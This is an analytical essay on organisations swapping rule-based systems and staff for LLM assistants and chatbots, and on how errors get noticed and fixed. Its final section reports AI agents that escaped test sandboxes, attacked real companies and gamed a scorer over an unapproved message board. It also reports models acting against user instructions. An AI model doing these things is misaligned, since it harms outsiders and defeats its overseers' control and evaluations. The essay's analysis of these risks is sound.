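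Rules are less obviously the right tool when there is no official text to translate. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write rules for predicting which start-up founders would succeed. Of the founders the rules picked, 37.5% succeeded, compared with 30.0% of those picked by GPT-4o, an older model that judged each founder directly. But on a measure that also penalised missed successes, the rules scored 25.0% and GPT-4o scored 25.7%. Investors can still read the rules to see why they rejected a founder, and the rules give the same founder the same answer each time.

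## Companies that brought rules back

Fixed rules do better than LLMs in laboratory tests on tasks with settled answers, so a company that has replaced such rules with an LLM may regret it. It can repair the LLM, restore some of the rules or live with the errors. If companies usually notice a bad replacement and fix it, the harm is temporary, whatever their reasons for switching. Voice assistants offer the clearest evidence on whether companies do this, because Amazon and Google replaced older software with LLMs on the same speakers, in the same homes and for many of the same commands.

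### How a spoken command reaches a lamp

The original Alexa and Google Assistant used trained models to recognise speech and sort requests, but people had decided in advance what each kind of request would do. "Turn on the kitchen light" passed through roughly four steps:

1. Speech recognition turned the sound into text.
2. The software matched the text to a template, such as "turn on" followed by the name of a device.
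3. It looked for "kitchen light" in the household's list of devices.
4. It sent that device a fixed "on" command.

Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, calls these systems "template matchers". They look for a keyword and then expect one to three more words, such as a station after "play radio". A request for "the light over the sink" usually failed unless a device had that name. Riedl's explanation appears in Digitpatrox's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), a repost of an article by Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of the technology site The Verge.

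An LLM-based assistant gets the same text, along with descriptions of the household's devices and the functions it can call. It has to decide whether to act or only reply, pick a function and a device, and write the call in the exact form the device's software accepts, such as `set_power("kitchen_2", "on")`. Ordinary software then runs the call. Riedl thinks composing the call is much harder than waiting for a keyword and adds another step where the assistant can make a mistake.

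Suppose the model gets each of those four choices right 99% of the time. It then gets all four right about 96% of the time ($0.99^4$), so a household that gives 20 commands a day sees five or six failures a week. Developers can force the model to write only valid calls, but a valid call can still switch on the wrong lamp.

### What reviewers found

After Tuohy switched to Alexa+, Amazon's LLM-based assistant, Alexa+ could not reliably run a saved routine for making coffee and gave a different reason for failing almost every time. The old assistants had nearly always turned on the lights if the user named them precisely. Tuohy found the new ones inconsistent at lights, timers, music and routines, but had seen Google's Gemini for Home only in guided demonstrations and relied on other users' reports to judge it. Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Tuohy that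 research there had also found the newer assistants less reliable.

Tuohy still chose Alexa+ as the smart-home software of the year. It could act on requests such as "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", and it made routines much easier to set up, though not easier to run.

Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* is more favourable. When its reviewer, Daniel Wroclawski, said "it's really damp in the bathroom", Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. The old Alexa had been terrible at understanding his five-year-old, whose pauses and repeated words confused it, but Alexa+ understood nearly every request. However, for weeks Alexa+ did not recognise a motorised curtain that Apple's older assistant, Siri, operated flawlessly, and it got both addresses wrong when Wroclawski ordered an Uber.

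These reviews conflict less than they seem to, because the same replacement can be an upgrade for one member of a household and a loss for another. People who have owned smart speakers for years have learned which phrases work and mostly stick to them, so the old system handled nearly all their requests. They gain little from an LLM and notice each new error. A five-year-old never learned those phrases, so the old system missed many of the child's requests and the LLM is a large improvement.

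In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), the German commentator Martin Thalberg describes naming a lamp and a brightness, which Alexa+ treated as a command for the heating. Thalberg went back to the old Alexa after a week, and wrote that a plain admission that it couldn't help was better than a system that misunderstood simple commands.

None of these reviewers published a success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 99% to 96%, a reviewer would need to give each assistant about 420 commands, or three weeks of use at 20 a day. Reviewers can tell without statistics that a routine fails almost every morning, but their general impressions that an assistant has become slightly better or worse are weak evidence.

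The older assistants had also declined before the LLMs arrived. Wroclawski had found Alexa increasingly buggy and had begun moving devices to other systems a couple of years earlier. Google removed features from Assistant in 2024 and again in 2025. According to Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, Google presented the first round of cuts as a way to focus on quality, but made the second to move devices to Gemini. Some users suspect, without proof, that Google made Assistant worse on purpose. Either way, a fair test would compare Gemini with Assistant as it was before the cuts.

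### A smaller model for simple commands

Google knew before the launch that simple commands would be a problem. Gizmodo's *Voice Assistants Are Begging for a Do-Over* quotes Anish Kattukaran, who runs the product side of Google Home, as saying that these commands have to "work 10 out of 10 times". Google therefore split the work between two systems. "Hey Google" reaches a pared-down, more constrained Gemini, which handles lights, timers and music. "Hey Google, let's chat" starts Gemini Live, which has more freedom to reason and hold a conversation.

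Kattukaran's standard is demanding, because even an assistant that gets each command right 99% of the time will get ten in a row right only 90% of the time. It is also hard to check with a small trial, because an assistant that works 74% of the time will still pass a ten-command test about once in twenty attempts.

The pared-down system is still a language model, so Google limited what it could do rather than bringing back the templates. Google evidently sees the split as temporary, since Kattukaran told Tuohy that the eventual aim is for the more powerful Gemini Live to run everything.

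It could have tried the templates first and sent an LLM only the requests they couldn't handle. Home Assistant, an open-source smart-home system, has offered a setting like this since December 2024. *Speaking to the Edge* (Hewitt, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Sheffield, explores another hybrid, which combines an LLM with "deterministic gatekeeping".

Such a hybrid is harder to build than it looks. Google advertised the command "Turn off all the lights, except for the office lights" in *Gemini for Home*, and a careless template would match only the first half and turn off the office lights too. The templates and the LLM also need to share a memory. If the templates turn off the living room lights and the user then says "turn them back on", the LLM needs a record of what the templates did.

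Those problems have solutions, so they don't fully explain why Amazon and Google rebuilt their assistants around LLMs. Riedl thinks both companies want an assistant that can chain services together, such as finding a restaurant, booking a table and ordering a car, which templates couldn't do. Riedl and Jain gave Tuohy the impression that the new assistants could be made to do nearly everything the old ones did, but that most companies aren't interested in doing the work. More capable assistants also bring in subscriptions, which few people would buy just to control their lights. Google Home Premium started at $10 a month, and Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month for people without Amazon Prime, according to *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (Roepel, 2026).

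Jain describes the choice as a trade between accuracy and a wider range of tasks. The companies made that trade for all their customers, though an owner who only wants to control lights and set timers might value accuracy more.

Apple was more cautious. It announced an LLM-based Siri in June 2024 but had still not released the full version in early 2026 because of concerns about its performance. In the meantime, customers kept the existing Siri, which could carry out commands such as opening a curtain.

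### Thirteen months of repairs at Google

Gemini for Home entered early access in late October 2025. Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)* reports that, over a couple of months of use, Gemini took quite a bit longer than Google Assistant to process commands and performed "about the same and sometimes worse".

Google then worked on speed. Android Central's *Google's Gemini for Home is finally useful enough* reported that in the spring Google shortened the assistant's long-winded replies and said common commands had become up to 40% faster. Android Authority's *Gemini for Home is now better at knowing when to ignore you* (2026) reports that Google sped up device commands again in late April. CE Pro's *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* (2026) adds that a complex home can slow the model down.

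Keverenge (2026) wrote in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* that simple tasks were still "recurring headaches" across Google's smart-home products a year after the launch. Two of the bugs Google fixed in November were fairly basic. The assistant sometimes lost track when a user turned off the living room lights and then asked for them back on, and sometimes said nothing was playing when asked to stop the music. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the same update finished releasing faster smart-home commands to early-access users.

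Steele quotes a user who had switched in 2025 and said that the devices had "gone back from unusable to usable". Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, also found that Gemini had improved dramatically after early problems, though one cheap smart plug no longer worked. These are impressions from a forum and a few journalists, but they agree with one another, and their timing matches Google's updates.

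Experience therefore led Google to fix much of what was wrong with the replacement in about 13 months. But Google did this by improving the LLM, and people who relied on the system to control their lights had a worse product in the meantime. Grush warns that a household that has switched to Gemini can't return to Assistant. Some speakers made by other companies stay on a limited version of Assistant after the switch, and Grush noticed that one of them now failed to understand requests more often. Google will retire Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, as Schenck reported in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (2026), just as Microsoft has set a closing date for its older chatbot tools.

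Amazon still let Thalberg return to the old Alexa in November 2026. That option protects customers, and it lets Amazon directly measure how many prefer the old system by counting those who go back. Google can only count complaints and the people who leave altogether.

### Fixed steps inside Agentforce

Salesforce put rules back into Agentforce, its platform that lets companies build LLM agents to answer customers and carry out tasks. In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on LLMs. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president of product marketing, said everyone at the company had had more confidence in LLMs a year earlier. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* gives two of her reasons, the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore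 specific instructions.

Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's technology chief, said that models began to leave out instructions once they had more than about eight. If a model followed each instruction 98% of the time, independently of the rest, it would follow all of them in 85% of conversations with eight instructions and in only 67% with 20. The actual share for long lists may be lower, because Krishnaprasad's remark implies that models also follow each instruction less reliably as the list grows.

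Vivint, an American home-security company with about 2.5 million customers, told its LLM agent to send a satisfaction survey after every customer contact, but the agent sometimes didn't, for no reason that anyone could find. Vivint and Salesforce fixed this with a deterministic trigger, an ordinary rule that sends the survey when a conversation ends, without relying on the LLM.

Salesforce executives also described "drift", in which an agent loses track of its task when the user asks about something else. An agent helping a customer fill in a form might answer a question about the weather and never return to the form. A script can't drift, because it stays on each question until the customer answers it.

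In October 2025, Salesforce introduced Agent Script, a language that lets developers combine fixed steps with an LLM. For a refund, a developer could require the agent to confirm the customer's identity and then check whether the purchase was less than 30 days ago. The LLM would handle the conversation around those steps but couldn't skip or reorder them. The model in the example above follows all eight of its instructions 85% of the time. If a developer moves five of them into fixed steps, the model follows all three that remain 94% of the time.

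Salesforce had earlier made the opposite change to its own service agent, removing the rule "Never mention another company's product". Both changes were probably right, because whether to mention a competitor depends on what the customer needs, while sending a survey after every conversation requires no judgement.

A Salesforce spokesperson denied that the company was backtracking on LLMs, and said it was being more intentional about how it used them. The company says it planned a hybrid of rules and LLMs all along, and there is decent evidence for this. Agent Script came out two months before the report in The Information, and Agentforce agents could call Salesforce's older rule-based automations from the start. But Parulekar's remark suggests that Salesforce underestimated how many rules it would need. Salesforce also has a commercial reason to recommend fixed steps, since they use less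 computing power than an LLM.

Agentforce customers were buying LLM agents and adding rules to them, rather than returning to the software they had before. Agentforce sales were growing at the time, and The Decoder put them on track for more than $500 million a year. Accounts of the Vivint case don't specify how the company sent its surveys before Agentforce, or whether the agent took over from a script or from staff. The cosmetic-treatment company Aesthetify ended up with much the same combination of a language model and rules when it added a filter to its chatbot.

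### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank restored staff

In two of the best-known reversals, companies brought back people rather than rules. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models in February 2024. It said the assistant handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month and did the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

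Klarna kept its LLM assistant and made it easier for customers to reach a person, though many accounts say the company gave up on AI. Later in 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the change.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, and said a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said it had not properly considered all the relevant factors, and let the 45 employees keep their jobs.

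Public accounts call the bank's system an AI voice bot but don't establish that it was an LLM. The bank reversed the job cuts but did not withdraw the bot, and neither company is known to have retired a reliable script. The cases show that companies can overestimate how much work an AI system will take over, but they don't show whether companies go back to rule-based systems.

### How often companies reverse a deployment

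Famous cases can't show how common reversals are. Ten known reversals would be 20% of the total if 50 companies had made a similar switch, but only 0.2% if 5,000 had. The count of ten may also be far too low, because a company that restores its old menus has no reason to announce it. It may also wrongly include cases like Klarna's, where the company never removed the LLM.

Surveys cover a known number of companies, but most don't measure how often companies bring rules back. S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed about 1,000 people at North American and European companies in 2025 and found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before production, up from 17% a year earlier. On average, companies scrapped 46% of projects between the first trial and wide use. A company that stops a trial has usually not yet switched off whatever the AI was meant to replace, so these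 figures are better evidence that companies drop bad projects early than that they reverse bad replacements later.

The consultancy Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027. This is a forecast whose deadline is still a year away, though people often repeat it as a failure rate.

Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, asked business leaders in 2025 about redundancies due to AI. Of the 39% who had made any, 55% said they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies. This evidence is more relevant because it covers decisions that companies had already carried out. But the question was about regret rather than reversal, and again about staff rather than rule-based systems.

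None of these surveys separates companies that replaced a rule-based system from those that had nothing comparable before. A useful survey would cover companies that had switched off a working script at least a year earlier, and record how many had restored it, how many had added fixed steps to the LLM, and how many had measured their error rate. The last figure would matter most, because a company that never measured its errors may have kept the LLM only because nobody knew there was a problem.

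### Who gets a bad replacement fixed

| Company | What the AI replaced | What the company changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A template-based assistant | Made the LLM faster and more reliable | About 13 months from early access |
| Vivint | Not reported | Added a fixed trigger for surveys | Not reported |
| Klarna | Mainly work done by people | Recruited more people alongside the LLM | About 15 months |
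| Commonwealth Bank | Work done by people | Cancelled 45 job cuts | About a month |

Google is the only one of the four companies whose case clearly began with rule-based software, and the only one that brought back neither rules nor staff.

The pressure to change came from people who could see the failure. People could see that a room was still dark, and Vivint could compare the number of surveys with the number of conversations. Commonwealth Bank's employees were answering the calls that had supposedly disappeared, and they could turn to a union and a tribunal, which probably explains why their case moved fastest. Nobody in these cases discovered the problem by checking a sample of the AI's answers. Companies are therefore much less likely to learn from experience to correct plausible wrong answers, which customers often don't notice.

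A company is also more likely to bring rules back if the old system still exists. Suppose a company would be $50,000 a year better off with its old script, because the LLM's errors cost it more than the LLM saves. If the script is still running, going back might cost $20,000, which the company recovers in five months. If the company waits two years, and by then the script is out of date and its authors have left, rebuilding it might cost $300,000, or six years' worth of the gain. The company will then probably keep the LLM, even if the errors also cost its customers $1 million a year.

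Adding one fixed step to an LLM, as Vivint did, costs far less than rebuilding a script. Companies that bring rules back will therefore most likely use a hybrid, even if they would have done better to keep the original script. The cost of rebuilding is also a reason to leave the old script running for the first few months after a switch, while someone compares its answers with the LLM's.

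## Government services after errors were reported

Public bodies don't lose customers when their software gives wrong answers. An annoyed Alexa+ owner can buy a different speaker, but only the government pays US Social Security benefits or runs Alaska's probate courts. The pressure to fix errors therefore has to come from reporters, auditors, politicians or voters. Four projects in the United States and Britain give some idea of how well that pressure works. None of them is known to have replaced a rule engine with an LLM, and one may not use an LLM to write its answers.

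### MyCity, from launch to removal

In October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, announced a chatbot that would answer business owners' questions about city rules. It was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. Its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The chatbot supplemented those web pages, which business owners could still read, and did not replace a rule engine.

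At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, said the chatbot had earned people's trust. Kim mentioned Air Canada's chatbot and added, "That can't happen to government". On 29 March the news sites The Markup and The City published an investigation showing that the city's chatbot had already given wrong answers about the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* recounts that the chatbot had said businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, which are both illegal in New York. It had also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal there except in rare circumstances.

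Mayor Adams kept the chatbot running. The following week he promised to fix the problems, and a senior adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared them to the early mistakes of the online map service MapQuest. The city also put a more prominent warning on the page not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot about this, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice". Reporters also asked it twice whether tenants can withhold rent when a landlord doesn't make repairs. Both replies were very different from the flat "no" that a tenants' lawyer had received, perhaps because the city was already changing the system.

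The city later improved some of the chatbot's answers and apparently limited it to a narrower range of questions, trading coverage for accuracy. Visitors had to accept its limitations before using it.

In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, named the chatbot as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* quotes him as calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February, 22 months after the investigation, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended".

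Mamdani admitted that saving half a million dollars, about 0.004% of $12 billion, would not close the gap. The errors probably mattered more than the savings, because a member of his transition team had read the reporting and suggested the chatbot as a place to save money. Nobody is known to have measured how often the chatbot was wrong. The reporters' questions showed that it could give dangerous answers, but they were not a random sample of what business owners asked.

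### Social Security's telephone agent

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to about 74 million Americans. People who called its national number could use an automated menu for simple requests, such as replacing a Medicare card, or wait for an employee. In April 2025 the agency added a phone bot that asks callers how it can help.

Former officials told KFF Health News, in *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, that the Social Security Administration had tested such a bot under President Biden and decided it was not ready. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the agency's chief information officer, said her team had wanted to clean up the policy information behind it first so that its answers would be consistent and accurate. The new administration released it anyway. These accounts come from people who worked for the previous administration, and the agency did not answer the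 reporter's questions.

It is unclear whether this bot uses an LLM. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, published by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, describes it as generative AI. But the bot responds to 74 frequently asked questions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The former officials had also heard that its replies were canned. Its reported errors look like those of an intent classifier. One caller who asked whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment was told about a retirement programme for railroad workers and about domestic partnerships. People probably wrote the answers, though an LLM may be sorting the questions.

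No error rate for the bot is public. AARP called about 25 times, which it admits was not a scientific test, and found that the bot sometimes couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. In the agency's own survey, an average of 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their problem at first contact. But callers who dealt only with the automated service could not take the survey, so it can't be used to estimate the bot's error rate.

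The agency does measure how many calls it handles. The auditors found that automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 300,000 the year before. That may overstate the increase, because until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses rather than calls, and one call could include several responses. In September 2025 automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls. A lawyer in Philadelphia told AARP that the bot sometimes hangs up once it has classed the question as answered. If the agency counts those calls as handled, its total could include calls that the bot answered wrongly.

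The agency's most prominent figure for waiting times, its "average speed of answer", was also misleading because it counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. If 72 of 100 callers accept that offer and the other 28 hold for an hour, the official average is about 17 minutes. For June 2025 the agency reported 13.3 minutes, while people who stayed on the line waited 64.5 minutes on average, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The auditors confirmed that the agency had calculated its figures correctly and that service had improved over the year.

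The bot may have contributed little to that improvement. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the national number, and the official average fell to 7.5 minutes that month. The auditors attributed the improvement to both the new phone platform and these staff changes. In ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026), the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, claims that phone waits have fallen by 75%, while critics say temporary staff transfers have moved the delays elsewhere.

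Unlike the commissioner, who could withdraw the bot, members of Congress could only ask questions. In a letter dated 24 June 2025, senators complained about the bot and the agency's plan to extend it to field offices (Government Executive, 2025). The agency kept the bot. The Philadelphia lawyer said it had improved dramatically since its release, though clients still complained about it.

The agency had dropped another automated system much faster. In April 2025 it introduced what senators described as an AI algorithm to detect fraud in claims made by phone. According to a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, the system flagged two claims out of more than 110,000 and slowed processing by 25%, and the agency scrapped it soon after launch. The agency faced a public outcry, but it also had two figures that made the failure obvious. It has published no comparable figure for the phone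 bot's answers.

### Alaska's probate assistant

Probate is the court process for transferring a dead person's property. Alaskans who handled it without a lawyer had to work from the court system's forms and guidance. To help them, the courts commissioned an LLM assistant, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), with a grant from the National Center for State Courts, and the legal technology company LawDroid built it. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes how court staff extracted frequently asked questions from legal documents and turned them into question-and-answer pairs for the assistant to draw on.

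Despite that preparation, the developers found that the assistant sometimes invented legal principles in an initial test with 91 legal questions. The project's leaders delayed its release. A consultant told NBC News that the project, which was meant to take three months, had taken more than a year and three months, according to Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions*. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said, "we need to be 100% accurate, and that's really difficult with this technology".

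An assistant's accuracy is also difficult to check. An assistant that answers all 91 test questions correctly could still have a true error rate of about 3%. The court system released AVA in January 2026, and no error rate for the released version is public.

The Alaska court system's caution did not earn it good publicity. NBC News reported the delays under the headline *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), and the podcast Court Leader's Advantage (2026) described media coverage of the project as more sceptical than supportive. The errors in the 91-question test reached the developers rather than someone trying to settle a parent's estate, but the coverage might lead officials elsewhere to conclude, mistakenly, that admitting to errors in testing is almost as embarrassing as having reporters find them.

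### GOV.UK Chat's pilots

GOV.UK is the British government's main website. The Government Digital Service, which runs it, built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. Like MyCity, it was an LLM that used official web pages to answer questions. The team tested it internally in three phases and then with a dozen users, before inviting 1,000 people to try it.

Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the AI system's answers useful. But the answers were not accurate enough for a government website, and some contained invented information. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The team decided to keep working on the system rather than release it.

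In the first of two public pilots that followed, 10,136 people asked a web version of GOV.UK Chat 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions through the GOV.UK phone app. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

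If both rates apply to the same questions, 1,000 questions within the chatbot's scope would produce 792 accurate answers, 88 inaccurate ones and 120 without an answer. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed left out part of what the user needed, so not all of the 88 would be false. An omission can still be serious, for example if the missing part is an exception that disqualifies the user.

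*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes how the developers changed the chatbot in response to the pilots. They divided web pages into sections that kept their headings, so that the search component could find the relevant passage without losing its context. They gave the LLM a fixed set of ways to respond, such as answering from official guidance or declining to give advice. They also added one check that blocks inappropriate questions and another that examines each answer before the user sees it. Some people in the web pilot had received no answer because of how they phrased their question, so the chatbot now asks users to clarify such questions.

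The team won't fix individual answers, because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every improvement has to work across all of them. A wrong answer is therefore harder to correct than a wrong sentence on a web page.

The chatbot became available in the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the web pages remain available and that app users have to opt in to the chatbot.

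LITRG, a British group that publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested the released version that May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes asking whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot's answer was no, but the giver may owe tax as if the house had been sold at its market value. LITRG suspected that accuracy on tax was below 90%, though its sample was small. Lower accuracy on tax would be consistent with a 90% average across all topics.

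The Government Digital Service did not compare the first version of GOV.UK Chat with the website's search function, because its existing measures were unsuitable. Users of the later versions said the chatbot saved them time, so it is plausibly an upgrade for people who find the website hard to use. But a comparison would have to count how many of them leave with the wrong answer from the chatbot and from the website.

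### Testing before launch and testing in public

| Project | What people used before | Public error rate | Who could stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity | City web pages | None known | The mayor | Removed 22 months after the investigation |
| Social Security phone bot | An automated menu and staff | None known | The agency's commissioner | Kept despite complaints |
| Alaska's AVA | Court forms and guidance | None known | The court system's leaders | Released about a year late |
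| GOV.UK Chat | Web pages and helplines | 10% of answers below standard | The Government Digital Service | Released in the app after pilots |

In the second half of 2023, New York and Britain each had to decide how widely to release an LLM chatbot that answered questions using government web pages. Such models made many more mistakes then than they do now. Britain limited its chatbot to invited users, while New York offered its chatbot to every business owner in the city. Five months later, a New York official was still citing people's trust in the chatbot as a success. Someone who doesn't know the law on tips can't recognise a wrong answer about it, so a lack of complaints was weak evidence that the chatbot was accurate.

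GOV.UK Chat was still wrong fairly often when it was released, but its developers knew roughly how often. They could decide whether that error rate was acceptable for an optional tool alongside the original pages, and tell whether a change had made the answers better or worse. New York's officials could fix the answers that reporters had published, but without a measured error rate they had no good way to know whether the rest were improving.

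Britain's Government Digital Service attributes the rise in GOV.UK Chat's accuracy both to its data scientists and to advances in the models, so an agency that waited would also have had a better chatbot by 2026. But waiting also delays any benefit to the public. During the 32 months GOV.UK Chat took to get from prototype to release, people who might have got a quick answer from it had to search the website or phone a helpline.

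Four cases are too few to show how much testing helps, and the agencies that tested longest may also have been more careful in other ways. Britain had its own data scientists, while critics of MyCity complained that it relied on outside contractors. Robodebt used a fixed formula and still ran for more than four years, so slow correction is not unique to LLMs.

### Politics, budgets and procurement

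A politician who has announced an AI project has a personal reason to keep it. Adams had presented the chatbot as part of a once-in-a-generation opportunity, and withdrawing it five months later would have been embarrassing. Mamdani did not have this problem and could cite the chatbot as an example of his predecessor's waste. The decision at Social Security also changed with the administration, but in the opposite direction, when the new administration released a bot that the previous one had held back.

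This evidence is suggestive, but nobody has published internal records showing why Adams kept the chatbot or why Social Security released its bot when it did. The contractor on MyCity recalled that the question in every conversation with city officials was "How do we get to yes?", which could reflect political pressure or ordinary enthusiasm. A project with political backing can still be tested carefully. GOV.UK Chat is one of the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a set of projects the government wants to promote, but Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published three months after the launch, reported the chatbot's accuracy and called it experimental.

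Budget pressure is easier to document at Social Security. The agency lost roughly 7,500 employees, or 13% of its staff, between January 2025 and January 2026, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, by the left-leaning American think tank CBPP. More than 3,000 of them had served the public in field offices or on the national phone number. Such losses give the agency a strong reason to let a bot answer calls. But its staff had been developing the bot before the cuts, so the cuts explain the timing of its release better than the decision to build it.

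In New York, budget pressure was a reason against keeping the chatbot, probably because it saved little staff time. A phone bot saves an employee's time when it handles a call, whereas MyCity's chatbot answered questions that business owners could already look up on pages the city maintained anyway. A government short of money might therefore adopt a chatbot that takes work from staff and close one that only supplements a website, even if the two are equally accurate. Britain hopes GOV.UK Chat will take work from staff by reducing demand on helplines that receive more than 100,000 calls a day.

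The best evidence on procurement comes from a project that did not involve AI. In February 2020 the Social Security Administration (SSA) hired the telecoms company Verizon to replace its phone systems. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Administration of the Next Generation Telephony Project Contract* (2025) reports that the new system divided callers among six queues and could not move them between queues, so a caller could be disconnected in one queue while employees were free in another. The agency had identified this fault at the design stage and confirmed in its own tests that Verizon had not fixed it.

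The agency started using the system in November 2023 anyway, because delays had left it dependent on a temporary system that kept failing. Once the new system was in use, the agency had much less power to make Verizon fix the fault. The contract required the finished service to be available 99.999% of the time, but lacked adequate quality standards for design and construction. Ten months after the launch, the agency moved to another platform, having paid Verizon more than $160 million for the one it abandoned.

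An LLM chatbot could easily be available 99.999% of the time and still give wrong answers. A public body would therefore need a contract that also sets a minimum accuracy on questions the supplier has not seen, and lets the body refuse a chatbot that falls short. It would also need an old system that works well enough to keep running until a chatbot meets that standard.

Procurement may have influenced the adoption of the phone bot more directly. Social Security needed a new phone system regardless of its views on AI, and the platform that replaced Verizon's included a question-and-answer chatbot. Bundling would have made the bot easier to adopt, as it does with office software, but there is no public evidence that it was the deciding factor.

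## Whether the same pressures apply to more capable and less controllable systems

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. An agent can act on its own mistakes, for example by paying the wrong claim or deleting a file. Some researchers worry that organisations will accept capable systems that nobody can fully control for much the same reasons that they accepted unreliable chatbots. The argument has four steps:

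1. An organisation adopts a system when its own gain exceeds the part of the harm it expects to pay for.
2. More capable systems do more valuable work, so the gain rises.
3. When people can't fully control a system, the harm is often rare, appears late or falls on outsiders, so the organisation notices or pays for little of it.
4. Organisations therefore adopt capable systems before anyone can control them reliably.

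Suppose an agent that settles insurance claims saves an insurer $40 on each one. Once in 10,000 claims it does something seriously harmful, such as exposing customers' medical records, at a total cost of $1 million, or an average of $100 a claim. If the insurer pays a fifth of that cost, it gains $20 per claim, while everyone together, including the insurer, loses $60. Because the agent saves so much, the insurer accepts poor control that it would reject in a simple chatbot that carried the same risk but saved only $3 per contact.

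The argument fails if control improves fast enough. If serious failures become ten times rarer, the average harm per claim falls to $10 and everyone together gains $30 per claim. But an insurer that trusts the agent more may also give it more records and larger payments to handle. If each failure does 20 times as much damage as a result, the average harm rises to $200 per claim, twice the original figure.

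### Failing at a task and ignoring limits

An unreliable system, such as a chatbot that misstates a refund policy, tries to do what its user asked and fails, while an uncontrollable one pursues something else or resists correction. In research on what it calls agentic misalignment, Anthropic describes models with their own motivation that act against a user's instructions in order to protect another model or steer a human colleague. An organisation can correct a web page that misleads its chatbot, but it has to discover what a secretive agent did before it can correct anything.

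In cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded a malicious software package and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic's own assessment was that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, never hid evidence, and in some cases tried to stop. The models seem to have been honestly mistaken about where they were, but that may not fully explain the attacks. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

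*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more worrying case at OpenAI in July, when agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. They were still pursuing a good score rather than rebelling, but they ignored nearly every limit on how to get one. The attack also harmed an outside company, which disclosed it five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

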